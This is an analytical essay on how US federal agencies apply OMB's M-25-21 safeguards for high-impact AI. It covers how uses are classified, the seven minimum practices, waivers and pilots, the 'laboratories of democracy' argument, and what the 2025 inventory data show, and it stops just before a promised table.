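# Do agencies learn from designing their own AI safeguards, or does protection fragment?

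## What the federal rules fix and what they leave to each agency

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence to look for fraud, review documents, model the weather and help decide how they treat individual people. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) gives the example of REACH VET, a model the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to identify veterans at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, decides what safeguards such uses need. Its current rules are in a 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21.

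M-25-21 requires every agency to apply a short list of safeguards to its riskiest uses of AI, but lets each agency decide how to carry out many of them. Defenders of this decentralization expect agencies to try different controls and copy the ones that work, while critics expect uneven and often weak protection. Both predictions depend on how much discretion the rules leave to agencies, and over what.

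### How the rules came about

In December 2020 President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), which set nine principles for civilian uses of AI, including that they be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. He also told agencies to draw up a yearly inventory of their AI uses and share it with one another and the public. Congress wrote the inventory into law for five years in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), so the statutory duty lapses around early 2028 unless Congress extends it. After President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, OMB turned broad principles into required practices in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. Trump rescinded Biden's order on returning to office, and in the White House's *Executive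 Order 14179* (2025) he gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10. OMB issued the revised memorandum, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. It kept much of the old one: a Chief AI Officer in each agency, the inventory, a list of practices for risky uses, and a power to waive them.

### Which AI the rules cover

M-25-21 applies to all executive agencies, including the independent regulators that Trump had left out in 2020. Even a very simple system can count as AI, but software that only follows rules written by people does not.

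The large gap in the federal rules is national security. OMB leaves out any AI that forms part of a national security system, roughly the systems that serve intelligence work, military command and weapons. For these it points agencies to the Pentagon's and the intelligence director's own principles and to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats this. The intelligence agencies need not apply the safeguards or publish an inventory even for their other systems, although OMB encourages them to apply the safeguards. The Department of Defense must apply the safeguards outside its national security systems, but it need not list its uses. M-24-10 required it to publish totals, but OMB has dropped that requirement. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta,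 2026) reports that the president wants these agencies to work more closely with AI companies.

### Deciding whether a use is high-impact

The safeguards apply only to what OMB calls high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". Human sign-off does not exempt it. But OMB does not define "principal basis", and it accepts that AI can be used in a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The agency therefore has to judge how much weight, for example, a caseworker actually gives to a score.

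To help agencies judge which uses are high-impact, OMB lists fifteen categories that it presumes qualify. They include medical diagnosis, identification of criminal suspects, risk assessments of foreign nationals, traffic control, decisions on loans and benefits, federal hiring, and translation that directly informs an agency's decision. The list, which is not exhaustive, resembles the one in M-24-10, but the trade news site FedScoop noticed that it no longer names election integrity or the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent.

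An agency can rebut the presumption with a determination, a written finding that a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could make one, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Now any "appropriate agency official" can make one and notify the Chief AI Officer, who may overturn it at any time. OMB's instructions on reporting are inconsistent. The body of M-25-21 requires the Chief AI Officer to give determinations to OMB "upon request", but the table of deadlines at the end requires agencies to report them every year.

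The wording of the presumption has also changed, which may matter more than who signs. M-24-10 presumed a risk whenever AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome in a listed area. The presumption in M-25-21 covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for the decision. An official who thinks a tool falls short of that could argue that the presumption never arose and no written determination is due. Other passages suggest otherwise, since OMB asks for a document whenever an agency excludes a use in these categories from the definition.

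Federal hiring shows how much depends on the phrase. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, but the government's personnel office told agencies in August 2026 that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

### The seven minimum practices

Once a use counts as high-impact, the agency owes it seven things:

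1. A test before deployment that reflects the results the agency expects in the real world, and a plan for reducing risks. An agency that cannot see a vendor's model or data may query the product and study its answers, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.
2. A written impact assessment. It covers the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, a schedule for reassessment, costs, the comments of an independent reviewer, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.
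3. Monitoring after deployment, with periodic human review "where feasible", to catch declining performance or unlawful effects.
4. Training for the people who operate the system, at intervals the agency chooses.
5. Human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Timely human review and a chance to appeal for people whom an AI-enabled decision harms, "when appropriate". An agency may extend an appeals process it already has.
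7. A way for users and the public to give feedback, again "where appropriate".

M-24-10 was more specific on several of these. Agencies had to review each risky use at least once a year and retest it in real conditions. For AI that affected people's rights, they also had to check whether it performed worse for some demographic groups, tell people when it contributed to an adverse decision about them, and let them choose a human instead where practicable. OMB has removed all of these duties and added a few requirements, notably the cost analysis and the signature. The signature identifies who is responsible for each risk, which is useful if something goes wrong, but it does not by itself reduce the risk.

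Agencies had until 3 April 2026, 365 days after M-25-21 was issued, to put the practices in place and document them. That was sixteen months later than the M-24-10 deadline of 1 December 2024. An agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. On paper this is stricter than before, because M-25-21 does not let agencies ask OMB for an extension, while M-24-10 allowed one of up to a year. But each agency judges its own compliance unless OMB asks to see the documents.

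GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that OMB's government-wide guidance does not fully address the main privacy risks, and it asked OMB to give agencies more direction.

### Pilots and waivers

A high-impact use can also run without some or all of the seven practices. The first route is a pilot. OMB exempts a pilot if it is limited in scale and duration, the Chief AI Officer certifies it and the agency tracks that certification centrally, people can opt in and out when possible, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. M-24-10 had no such exemption. It excused only evaluating products before purchase and testing under controlled conditions, and it encouraged pilots, with safeguards in place, as a last stage of testing.

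The other route is a waiver, by which the Chief AI Officer excuses one AI application from one or more practices. The officer may grant one if compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must decide personally, after a risk assessment of that system, recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB does not have to approve it. The two grounds are word for word the same in both memoranda, so the texts do not seem to support Langevin's description of the waiver standard as more permissive than the one under Biden. The rules were loosened in the pilot exemption, in determinations and in the practices themselves.

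| Matter | Fixed for all agencies | Left to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact test | The definition and fifteen presumed categories | Whether the output is a "principal basis"; which official makes a determination |
| Testing | A test before deployment and a plan for reducing risks | The method, the measures and the pass mark |
| Impact assessment | The seven topics | The depth; who signs; who reviews, so long as the reviewer works in the agency and did not help develop the AI |
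| Monitoring | Monitoring itself, and a schedule for reassessment | How often to reassess |
| Oversight | Trained operators and some human oversight | How much oversight, and whether a fail-safe is practicable |
| Appeals and feedback | Human review, a chance to appeal, a way to comment | When these are "appropriate"; whether to reuse an old appeals process |
| Waivers | Two grounds, a personal decision by the Chief AI Officer, yearly recertification, a report to OMB | Whether a ground applies |
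| Pilots | Limited scale and duration; certification | What "limited" means; which practices are practicable |
| Non-compliance | The duty to stop | The finding that a use does or does not comply |

### One tool at two agencies

Suppose a housing agency and a disaster-relief agency buy the same tool from the same vendor. The tool reads grant applications and scores each one from 0 to 100 on how likely the applicant is to be ineligible. At both agencies, a caseworker makes the final decision.

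Officials at the housing agency watch their caseworkers for a month and find that the caseworkers take a quick look at each file and reject almost everyone with a score above 80. The officials conclude that the score is a principal basis for the decision, so the seven practices apply. An official at the disaster agency reasons that the score only determines the order in which caseworkers open the files, and records this reasoning for the Chief AI Officer. Under M-25-21, the agency then has no further obligations to the applicants.

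Even if the Chief AI Officer there disagrees and declares the tool high-impact, the rules still allow protection to differ a good deal between the two agencies. The housing agency could test the tool on 2,000 old applications, have its privacy office review the assessment, repeat the exercise every year, and offer anyone it rejects a review by a second caseworker. The disaster agency could send the vendor some test data, choose a reviewer from another technology team, and plan to reassess in three years. Its Chief AI Officer could waive the feedback requirement, arguing that it would delay emergency payments. Or the agency might start with a nine-month pilot in three counties and apply whichever practices it finds practicable.

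Some of the difference may be sensible, since a delay harms a family without shelter more than it harms most applicants for a housing grant. Langevin accepts such differences because risks vary with an agency's mission. The worry is fragmentation, where protections differ because of an agency's staffing or habits rather than its risks or mission. M-25-21 does not require anyone outside an agency to check why its protections differ from those elsewhere, and agencies can classify their AI uses badly. The Small Business Administration's inspector general wants the agency to improve its high-impact classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

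At either agency, an applicant whom the tool wrongly flags might never learn that a tool was involved, and an appeal is less useful to someone who does not know what to challenge. The applicant also cannot enforce M-25-21 in court, because OMB wrote it to govern agencies and not to create rights for the public. Any legal claim must rest on other law.

### What passes from one agency to another

If a third agency were thinking of buying the tool and wanted to know whose safeguards worked better, it would first check the inventories. In *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies to submit theirs by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. Agencies may leave out what the law allows them to withhold, but not to avoid embarrassment. For each fully deployed high-impact use, they answer nine questions about safeguards, such as whether they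 tested the AI before deployment and whether an appeals process exists. Seven of the nine are multiple choice, and none asks for an error rate, a test result or the number of successful appeals. The third agency would learn that the housing agency has an appeals process, but not whether that process catches mistakes.

It would learn less about the disaster agency, because the nine questions do not apply to pilots or to uses that officials have determined are not high-impact. The exemption for pilots is awkward for anyone who hopes agencies will learn by trying things out, since agencies are most likely to try something new in a pilot.

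Published summaries could fill part of the gap. Agencies must release a summary of every determination and waiver, with the reasons, or state that they have none. OMB set a date, 3 April 2026, and a place on each agency's website for publishing the waiver summaries. Its 2025 reporting instructions don't set a date or place for the determination summaries.

Agencies must also share custom-built AI code, including trained models, with the rest of the government, unless the law, a contract, security or a risk to their own operations prevents it. This rule would help little with a vendor's product. OMB does tell agencies to reuse one another's "assessments of AI performance", which is what the third agency needs, but it sets up no way to share them.

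OMB chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, which brings together the Chief AI Officers of the large agencies and some White House and intelligence staff. Its mandate runs until April 2030 unless OMB extends it. The Council is to coordinate the use of AI across agencies, help them comply with M-25-21, and develop and promote shared templates, formats, technical resources and model examples of AI use. Under M-24-10, the equivalent body had a more specific task: to share lessons learned, including lessons about responding to AI incidents that may have harmed someone, and to share resources for testing and monitoring. M-25-21 mentions sharing best practices only as a general aim, and OMB has not assigned anyone to collect and compare agencies' test results.

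## The argument for letting agencies experiment, premise by premise

The hope that agencies will learn from one another's safeguards comes from an older argument about the American states. Judges and journalists often call the states "laboratories of democracy" because they try out policies and the rest of the country can see what works. They trace the idea to Justice Louis Brandeis, who compared a state to a laboratory in his dissent in the Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932).

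### The ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma declared the making and selling of ice a public business. Anyone who wanted to enter it needed a license from a state commission, which could refuse if existing plants met local demand. The New State Ice Company had a license and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City. When Liebmann bought land there and started building an ice plant without a license, the company sued to stop him.

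Six justices sided with Liebmann. Justice George Sutherland wrote for them that ice was an ordinary private business, like baking or shoemaking, and that the license law protected established firms from competition at the expense of their customers. He concluded that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking away liberty without due process of law. Sutherland accepted that states may experiment, but not with what he called "essentials of liberty".

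Brandeis would have upheld the law. He was writing in the third year of the Great Depression, when many people blamed unbridled competition for the country's troubles. He wrote that nobody knew whether licenses would help, and that they might do more harm than the problem they were meant to solve. But science and invention had advanced by trial and error, he argued, so judges should be slow to forbid a trial in economic policy. He thought the country was lucky to have states, because one of them could "serve as a laboratory" and try something new "without risk to the rest of the country".

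The Court never overruled the majority's decision, but the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* notes that later rulings recognizing broad powers to legislate have effectively superseded it.

### How the metaphor changed, and what critics say about it

Brandeis wanted judges to leave legislatures alone. He asked for freedom to experiment for "the States and the Nation", without arguing that states were better at it. In *The "States-as-Laboratories" Metaphor in State Constitutional Law*, Gardner (1996) reads Brandeis's famous sentence about laboratories as a last plea to the majority. If the Court had to forbid such experiments, it should at least let the states try them, because a state could harm only itself. Golden and Levinson, in *Splitting the Atom of False Scientism in Constitutional Law*, point out that Brandeis did not write the phrase "laboratories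 of democracy".

Brandeis wrote his sentence to argue for judicial restraint, but later judges used it to argue for limits on national power. When the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in 1995, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the states could now perform their role as laboratories. In 2022 Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted Brandeis to support a ruling that restricted the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon emissions. By then, Golden and Levinson report, more than 3,000 law review articles had cited the ice case for the laboratory idea.

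One historical criticism is that the laboratory metaphor does not suit decentralization. *Laboratories of Democracy?* (Tarr, 2001) traces the metaphor to Scientific Management, an early twentieth-century movement that studied and measured work to find the most efficient way to do each job. A good laboratory result holds everywhere, so if one state found the best policy, every other state would have a reason to adopt it, and the differences between them would disappear. Likewise, anyone who defends different safeguards because agencies will learn from the differences is defending a temporary arrangement. If two agencies use similar tools for similar purposes but still protect people very differently ten years later, they have probably not learned much from each other.

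Gardner objects that states do not experiment in any scientific sense. They have no control groups, and they adopt a policy because they hope it will work, so any knowledge is a by-product. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a policy succeeded. Gardner imagines a state that protects privacy by keeping more illegally obtained evidence out of trials. Even if judges elsewhere could calculate how much crime this caused, they would still have to decide how much crime the extra privacy was worth.

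This second difficulty is smaller for AI safeguards. Most officials would agree that wrongly denying someone a benefit is a failure, and an agency can count how many wrong denials a second caseworker reverses. But two agencies with the same figures could reasonably disagree about how long a family should wait for that second review.

Other critics doubt that a state can experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". After Colorado legalized the sale of marijuana, Nebraska and Oklahoma tried to sue it in the Supreme Court, which declined to take the case. Golden and Levinson use the dispute to show that one state's experiment can involve its neighbors against their will. They add that the laboratory metaphor leaves out the state's own citizens, who are the "lab rats". This second point applies most directly to agencies, because a bad safeguard that harms no other agency still leads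 to wrong decisions for the agency's own applicants.

### Telling an experiment from a difference

Experimenting with AI is different from experimenting with safeguards. Langevin, of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, suggests that the Trump administration gave agencies more discretion because it wanted faster adoption and fewer central requirements that could slow experimentation. This is experimentation with AI, and an agency that tries out ten chatbots learns nothing about safeguards unless it also compares ways of controlling them.

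Variation means only that agencies do different things. An experiment is a deliberate trial of a policy, whose result somebody measures against a comparison. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (2018), Wiseman and Owen list what a policy experiment needs:

- a hypothesis
- a difference in policy that tests the hypothesis
- some control over other influences
- data and analysis
- a written record
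- repetition, with adjustments

They accept what they call "tin-standard" experiments, with muddy hypotheses and uneven data, as well as studies that use unplanned differences. Even so, they conclude that much of what governments do in a federal system does not qualify as experimentation.

Diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government or agency to another. Learning is one possible reason for it: officials change a policy because of evidence about how it, or an alternative, worked. The political scientist Andrew Karch names competition and imitation as others in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024). Some states, for example, set up lotteries because they feared their residents were buying tickets across the border. Karch warns that bad ideas may spread when officials copy policies for reasons other than learning.

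Fragmentation is the hardest of these terms to apply, because nearly every agency can describe its own habits as a response to its mission.

The Department of Veterans Affairs has to worry most about veterans at risk of suicide whom its model misses, since an unnecessary phone call does little harm. A benefits agency that looks for fraud has to worry more about honest applicants whom its model flags. If the two agencies test their models differently for this reason, that is clearly not fragmentation, but it is not an experiment either, because neither agency is comparing its test with another.

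If an agency gives people weaker protection because it has too few staff, that is fragmentation. Langevin compares the Department of Homeland Security, which has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, with the small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C. When she looked at their compliance plans, the smaller agency's AI governance body was still working out its procedures. The agency's work is hardly low-risk, given the long dispute over algorithms in bail and sentencing. The plans describe procedures, not what happened to anyone, so they suggest a likely gap in protection but do not measure it.

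Langevin concludes from such cases that agencies facing different risks do not necessarily need different procedures for managing them. She argues that if each agency interprets the minimum practices and designs its own waiver process, the results will vary with the agency's capacity, not its mission.

The distinction is useful but a little too neat, because some differences in procedure do follow from the mission. A disaster agency may need an appeal that takes two days, while a housing agency can allow a month. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, sends waiver requests to a board of senior leaders as well as to the Chief AI Officer, and an agency with three simple AI tools hardly needs that. A better test is whether the difference would remain if both agencies had the same staff and money. If it would, the mission probably explains it. If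 the poorer agency would copy the richer one as soon as it could afford to, the difference is fragmentation.

Agencies' safeguards can also be too alike. The Department of Labor has an impact assessment form that records the risks of an AI use and assigns it a risk category. Suppose the department published the form and twenty agencies adopted it because it was free and looked thorough, without anyone checking whether it caught real problems. The form would spread, but the agencies would not learn whether it worked. Protection could still fragment even though every agency used the same form. A form that is good enough for sorting mail could miss the main dangers of a medical tool, leaving patients less protected than people waiting for letters.

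Fragmentation can even produce useful evidence. If one agency has a second caseworker check every rejection and another has nobody to do it, a careful researcher might learn how much the check helps by comparing the two. But that evidence would depend on the second agency rejecting people who never agreed to go without the check.

### The five premises

The argument for letting agencies design their own safeguards in the hope that they will learn depends on five claims, each of which could be false.

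1. **Agencies will design safeguards fitted to their risks.** If this is right, the riskiest uses should get the most testing and review, and agencies with similar uses should have broadly similar protections. It is wrong if safeguards depend mainly on how many staff an agency has or on what its vendor happens to supply, or if agencies with very different risks fill in the same form.

2. **The differences will show what works.** Agencies would have to record outcomes that others can compare, such as the number of wrongful denials or the share of appeals that succeed. The claim fails if they keep no such records. It also fails if the agencies with stronger safeguards have different tools, staff and applicants as well, so that nobody can tell what the safeguards contributed.

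3. **Agencies have reason to try things and report the results.** They need a reason to report failures too, since other agencies can learn as much from those. One worry is free riding: each agency may wait for another to pay for a trial and then copy the result. If agencies run few trials that OMB does not demand, or publish only their successes, the premise is false.

4. **Others will adopt what worked.** The spread of a safeguard does not prove this, because agencies may copy it for other reasons. A safeguard with good results should spread further than one with poor or unknown results. If untested safeguards spread just as easily, or well-tested ones stay where they began, agencies are not learning from each other.

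5. **People are adequately protected meanwhile.** Adequate protection does not have to be equal protection, so differences alone do not refute this. It is false if agencies keep harming people whom an available safeguard would have protected, or if those people have no way to find out and get a remedy.

A fair test of the fifth premise compares how people fare under decentralization with how they would fare under a national standard as real agencies would carry it out, not under a perfect one. A uniform rule protects people only if agencies follow it, and they often have not. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40 percent of the actions that the main federal AI policies required. Nearly half of agencies had also failed to publish an inventory.

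Constitutional law partly clarifies what "adequately" could mean. Gardner explains that states may give people more protection than the federal Constitution requires but not less, so any experiment takes place above a floor. The minimum practices look like a similar floor for agencies, but agencies can go below it through waivers and pilots.

The five premises support two arguments that are in tension. The first is about fit. If agencies know their own risks best (premise 1) and people are safe (premise 5), then agencies should design their own safeguards even if they never learn from one another, and those safeguards could differ forever. The second argument, about learning, needs premises 2, 3 and 4, and if it succeeds, the differences should shrink.

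Gardner noticed that admirers of the states often insist both that each state is unique and that other states can learn from it. If life in Texas is really so different from life in California, the two states can't learn much from each other. Likewise, the more closely a safeguard fits one agency's risks, the less useful it is to other agencies.

The two arguments fit together best where agencies with different missions do the same tasks. Nearly every agency hires people, for example, and many answer questions from the public. If one agency found a reliable way to catch errors in AI screening of job applicants, almost all the others could use it, whereas a safeguard for air traffic control has far fewer potential users. Evidence of learning is therefore most likely to appear in shared tasks, and if it is missing there, it is unlikely to exist in specialized ones.

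### How agencies differ from states

Even if the laboratory argument worked well for states, it might not work for agencies, which differ from states in at least four ways.

The first difference from states is that agencies all answer to one president. States have governors from two parties, and the political scientist Jacob Grumbach, whose work Golden and Levinson discuss, argues that states under opposing parties now form separate communities with little interest in each other's successes. Agencies do not have this problem at any one time, because an official at the housing department has no partisan reason to reject a good idea from the labor department. This supports premise 4.

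But a single president also pushes every agency in the same direction, which leaves fewer differences to learn from. This may also discourage honest reporting, since an official who finds that a tool is hurting people has to tell superiors who want agencies to adopt AI faster. And a new president can end a trial at every agency at once, whereas one election does not change policy in all fifty states on the same day. OMB replaced M-24-10 four months after agencies had to have its safeguards in place, too soon to learn much about how they worked.

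Agencies also have no voters of their own. Brandeis said that a state could serve as a laboratory "if its citizens choose". Residents who dislike the result can vote against the governor or, with more trouble, move away. A veteran cannot take a disability claim to a different department, and someone under court supervision has no choice. This weakens premise 5, because the people who bear the risk cannot easily correct a mistake. The effect on premise 3 is less clear. The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that the wish for reelection makes state politicians wary of risky experiments, and an agency head does not face reelection. But an agency head also wins no votes for a success and can still face an angry congressional hearing after a failure.

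Agencies often buy from the same vendors, and in August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a shared platform for general-purpose AI tools. If two agencies use the same tool with different safeguards, the effects of the safeguards are easier to see, which supports premise 2. Sharing tools also supports premise 4, because a control that works at one agency may need only a change of settings at another. But the vendor's standard controls could become everyone's safeguards. Agencies would then not have fitted safeguards to their own risks, and there would be no differences to compare. A flaw in the product could also harm people at many agencies at once, instead of at just one.

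Finally, agencies have a central authority that can require them to adopt what works. A state that discovers a better policy usually has to hope that other states notice. If one agency showed that a certain kind of appeal catches most of a tool's mistakes, OMB could require it everywhere. This is the biggest advantage agencies have over states, and it makes premise 4 much easier to satisfy because other agencies would have to adopt the safeguard whether or not they were interested in it. However, agencies might have less reason to report good results if a successful voluntary safeguard is likely to become a permanent duty.

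The federal government could also run the experiments itself. Wiseman and Owen argue that it is often well placed to do so because it has money and can coordinate centrally while working through offices around the country. Their main example is soil conservation. After the dust storms of the 1930s, the Department of Agriculture set up research stations in farming regions, tested ways to keep soil in place and showed farmers what worked. The program eventually produced hundreds of scientific papers. Wiseman and Owen also cite the legal scholar Michael Livermore, who favors "managed experimentation" by national, state and local governments together.

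In a fairly simple AI version, OMB could pick a common task, such as screening job applicants, and ask several agencies to try different kinds of human review in comparable offices. Because each agency would compare its own offices with one another, differences in mission would not distort the results. Planned variation of this kind weakens the case for leaving agencies alone and hoping that useful differences appear. OMB could also prevent learning in a way no single state can, by requiring every agency to adopt an untested safeguard at once, which would leave no agency for comparison.

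## How far agencies' safeguards differ, and why

If agencies fit their safeguards to their own risks, the uses that could do the most harm should get the most testing and review. Agencies that use similar tools for similar purposes should also protect people in roughly similar ways. The 2025 inventories, which most agencies published in early 2026, allow only a rough check of both predictions, because agencies report whether they have a safeguard, not whether it works.

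### What the 2025 inventory contains

OMB's combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies labeled 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that another 110 fell into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but officials decided that they did not meet the definition. That is roughly one exclusion for every four uses that agencies labeled high-impact.

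The share of high-impact uses varies widely among agencies. The percentages below for Justice and Homeland Security come from FedScoop, and their counts are estimates based on published percentages.

| Agency | Uses listed | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | about 113 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | about 55 | 23% |
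| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

VA has nearly half of all the high-impact uses in the inventory. Without VA, the share of uses that are high-impact falls to 7 percent. HHS and NASA list the most uses, but only three between them are high-impact. Because M-25-21's minimum practices apply only to uses labeled high-impact, HHS has promised very little under it, whatever its staff do in practice.

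### Why published totals disagree

Other published figures for the same inventory are quite different. GovExec reports 56 agencies and 105 percent growth since 2024. The Brookings study *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 41 agencies and 69 percent growth.

The growth rates differ because GovExec and Brookings started from different 2024 totals. GovExec compared 2025 with 1,757 uses, the total in OMB's first release of the 2024 inventory. That release came out on 17 December 2024 and covered 37 agencies, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (Werner, 2024). Brookings' percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130, so OMB seems to have added late submissions. The larger total is the fairer starting point because it leaves out fewer agencies.

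The two counts of agencies probably differ because they use different definitions of reporting. OMB tells an agency with no AI to send a notice saying so, and it lets agencies certify twenty common uses, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, on a single form. An agency that sent only the notice or only the form would have submitted something without listing any individual use.

Even 69 percent overstates how quickly agencies took up AI. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began listing research and development uses, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop there had been no major change in actual use. Without NASA in either year, growth falls to about 51 percent. OMB exempts most basic and applied research from the inventory, but agencies have interpreted that exemption differently. In interviews with Brookings, federal employees described other inconsistencies, such as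 some agencies listing statistical programming languages as AI and some listing one tool several times for different offices.

These habits also affect the high-impact shares. If NASA had listed its one high-impact use among 18 entries instead of 425, its share would have been almost 6 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

### What happened to the labels from 2024

Following the same uses from one year to the next avoids some of these problems. Brookings did this for the change from the Biden administration's labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", to the single label "high-impact". Agencies may drop identification numbers from their public lists, so Brookings matched entries by agency and name across the two years, which produced more than 1,000 pairs.

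In 2025, 85 percent (175) of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 still had a flag. Agencies downgraded the other 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Some of the downgraded tools help FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies added flags to eight uses that had none in 2024, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

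The new wording therefore did not cause agencies to remove labels wholesale. But the 85 percent covers only the 207 uses that Brookings could trace (the 175 plus the 32), out of 351 that agencies had flagged in 2024. The other 144 may have ended, changed their names or dropped out of the lists. Similarly, about 260 of the 445 high-impact uses in 2025 have no match in the earlier inventory.

Brookings also found that agencies had left out some of the required information about their safeguards, for example on testing, monitoring or appeals, for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation. It counted a safeguard as missing if the agency had marked it "in process" for a tool already in use. That seems right, because someone with a complaint today can't use an unfinished appeals process.

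A blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, however. Agencies were still filling in these fields in April 2026, when Brookings published its study. The Treasury Department's inspector general for tax administration found a similar gap in records at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Staff said they had checked the data behind their AI uses, but the agency had no documents on testing for four of the five uses in the inspector general's example, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). If staff did make those checks, taxpayers were better protected than the files suggest, but without records neither the inspector general nor another agency can tell how good the checks were.

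### The April 2026 deadline

After 3 April 2026, agencies had to stop any high-impact use that lacked the minimum practices. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

VA had by far the most work to do. It filled in all nine safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. This is the best evidence that agencies match protection to risk, since VA treats patients and can hurt them. However, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that VA's entries in OMB's 2025 publication had less detail about protecting veterans than the previous year's.

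The Labor Department said it had all the practices in place and had paused or ended any use that fell short. It had only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records.

NASA said its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, but recorded in its updated inventory that it was still developing its monitoring and had not completed an independent review. The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been a pilot. Its other two met some of the requirements, but the department gave no information about appeals for either.

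The Energy Department reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, so the practices for high-impact uses no longer applied to them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same for a records management system. EPA had not yet met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use, and its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows that it was still posting revised files in May.

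Energy may have downgraded its office assistant to correct a mistake rather than to evade the requirements, since an office assistant is an odd thing to call high-impact. But an agency that could not meet the deadline had a strong reason to reconsider its labels, and every label change that FedScoop reported at the deadline was a downgrade. Nobody outside these agencies checked whether the downgrades were right.

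FedScoop found only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, but it had also labeled the tool as not high-impact. Tools with that label don't need a waiver. The confusion arose even though the department had a High-Impact AI Working Group and a checklist for classifying uses.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had posted no updates when FedScoop published. Homeland Security was in a partial shutdown and did not fill in most of its missing fields until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

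### A fraud pilot missing from the inventory

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which oversees government-backed loans, told the public that it had no high-impact uses. It published its first AI inventory in March 2026, although it had used AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* reports that GAO learned the SBA had kept an internal list of 21 uses in 2024. Officials said that by March 2025 they had paused or ended any that had been in use.

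In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general reported that the agency had not finished its AI strategy, had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general was especially concerned about a fraud-detection pilot. In January the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the data analysis company Palantir, whose software was to look for fraud in pandemic loans. SBA (2026) said the tools would flag anomalies and identify signs of coordinated schemes.

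The inspector general believed this was a high-impact use. FedScoop reports that SBA managers said it was not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

The managers could argue that a flag only starts an inquiry and that a person decides what to do about the borrower. But an investigator with thousands of loans to review will mostly look at the ones the software flags, and borrowers flagged by mistake may have to defend themselves. Which view is right depends on how investigators use the flags, which the SBA had no process for checking.

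The pilot was also missing from the inventory, which is harder to defend because OMB requires agencies to list pilots whatever their label. M-25-21 might have excused the SBA from most of the practices if the agency's Chief AI Officer had certified the pilot as limited in scale and duration. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### Different readings of "principal basis"

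Officials at Homeland Security have also disagreed about what counts as a principal basis for a decision. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) exempted tools whose output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) labeled similar tools high-impact and noted that their output was not the "sole basis" for action. CBP's reading seems closer to M-25-21, since a score can be the main reason for a decision without being the only one. But CBP did not always read the definition this way, because many of Homeland Security's exemptions were at CBP as well as ICE, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

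The table lists tools that officials have classified in more than one way.

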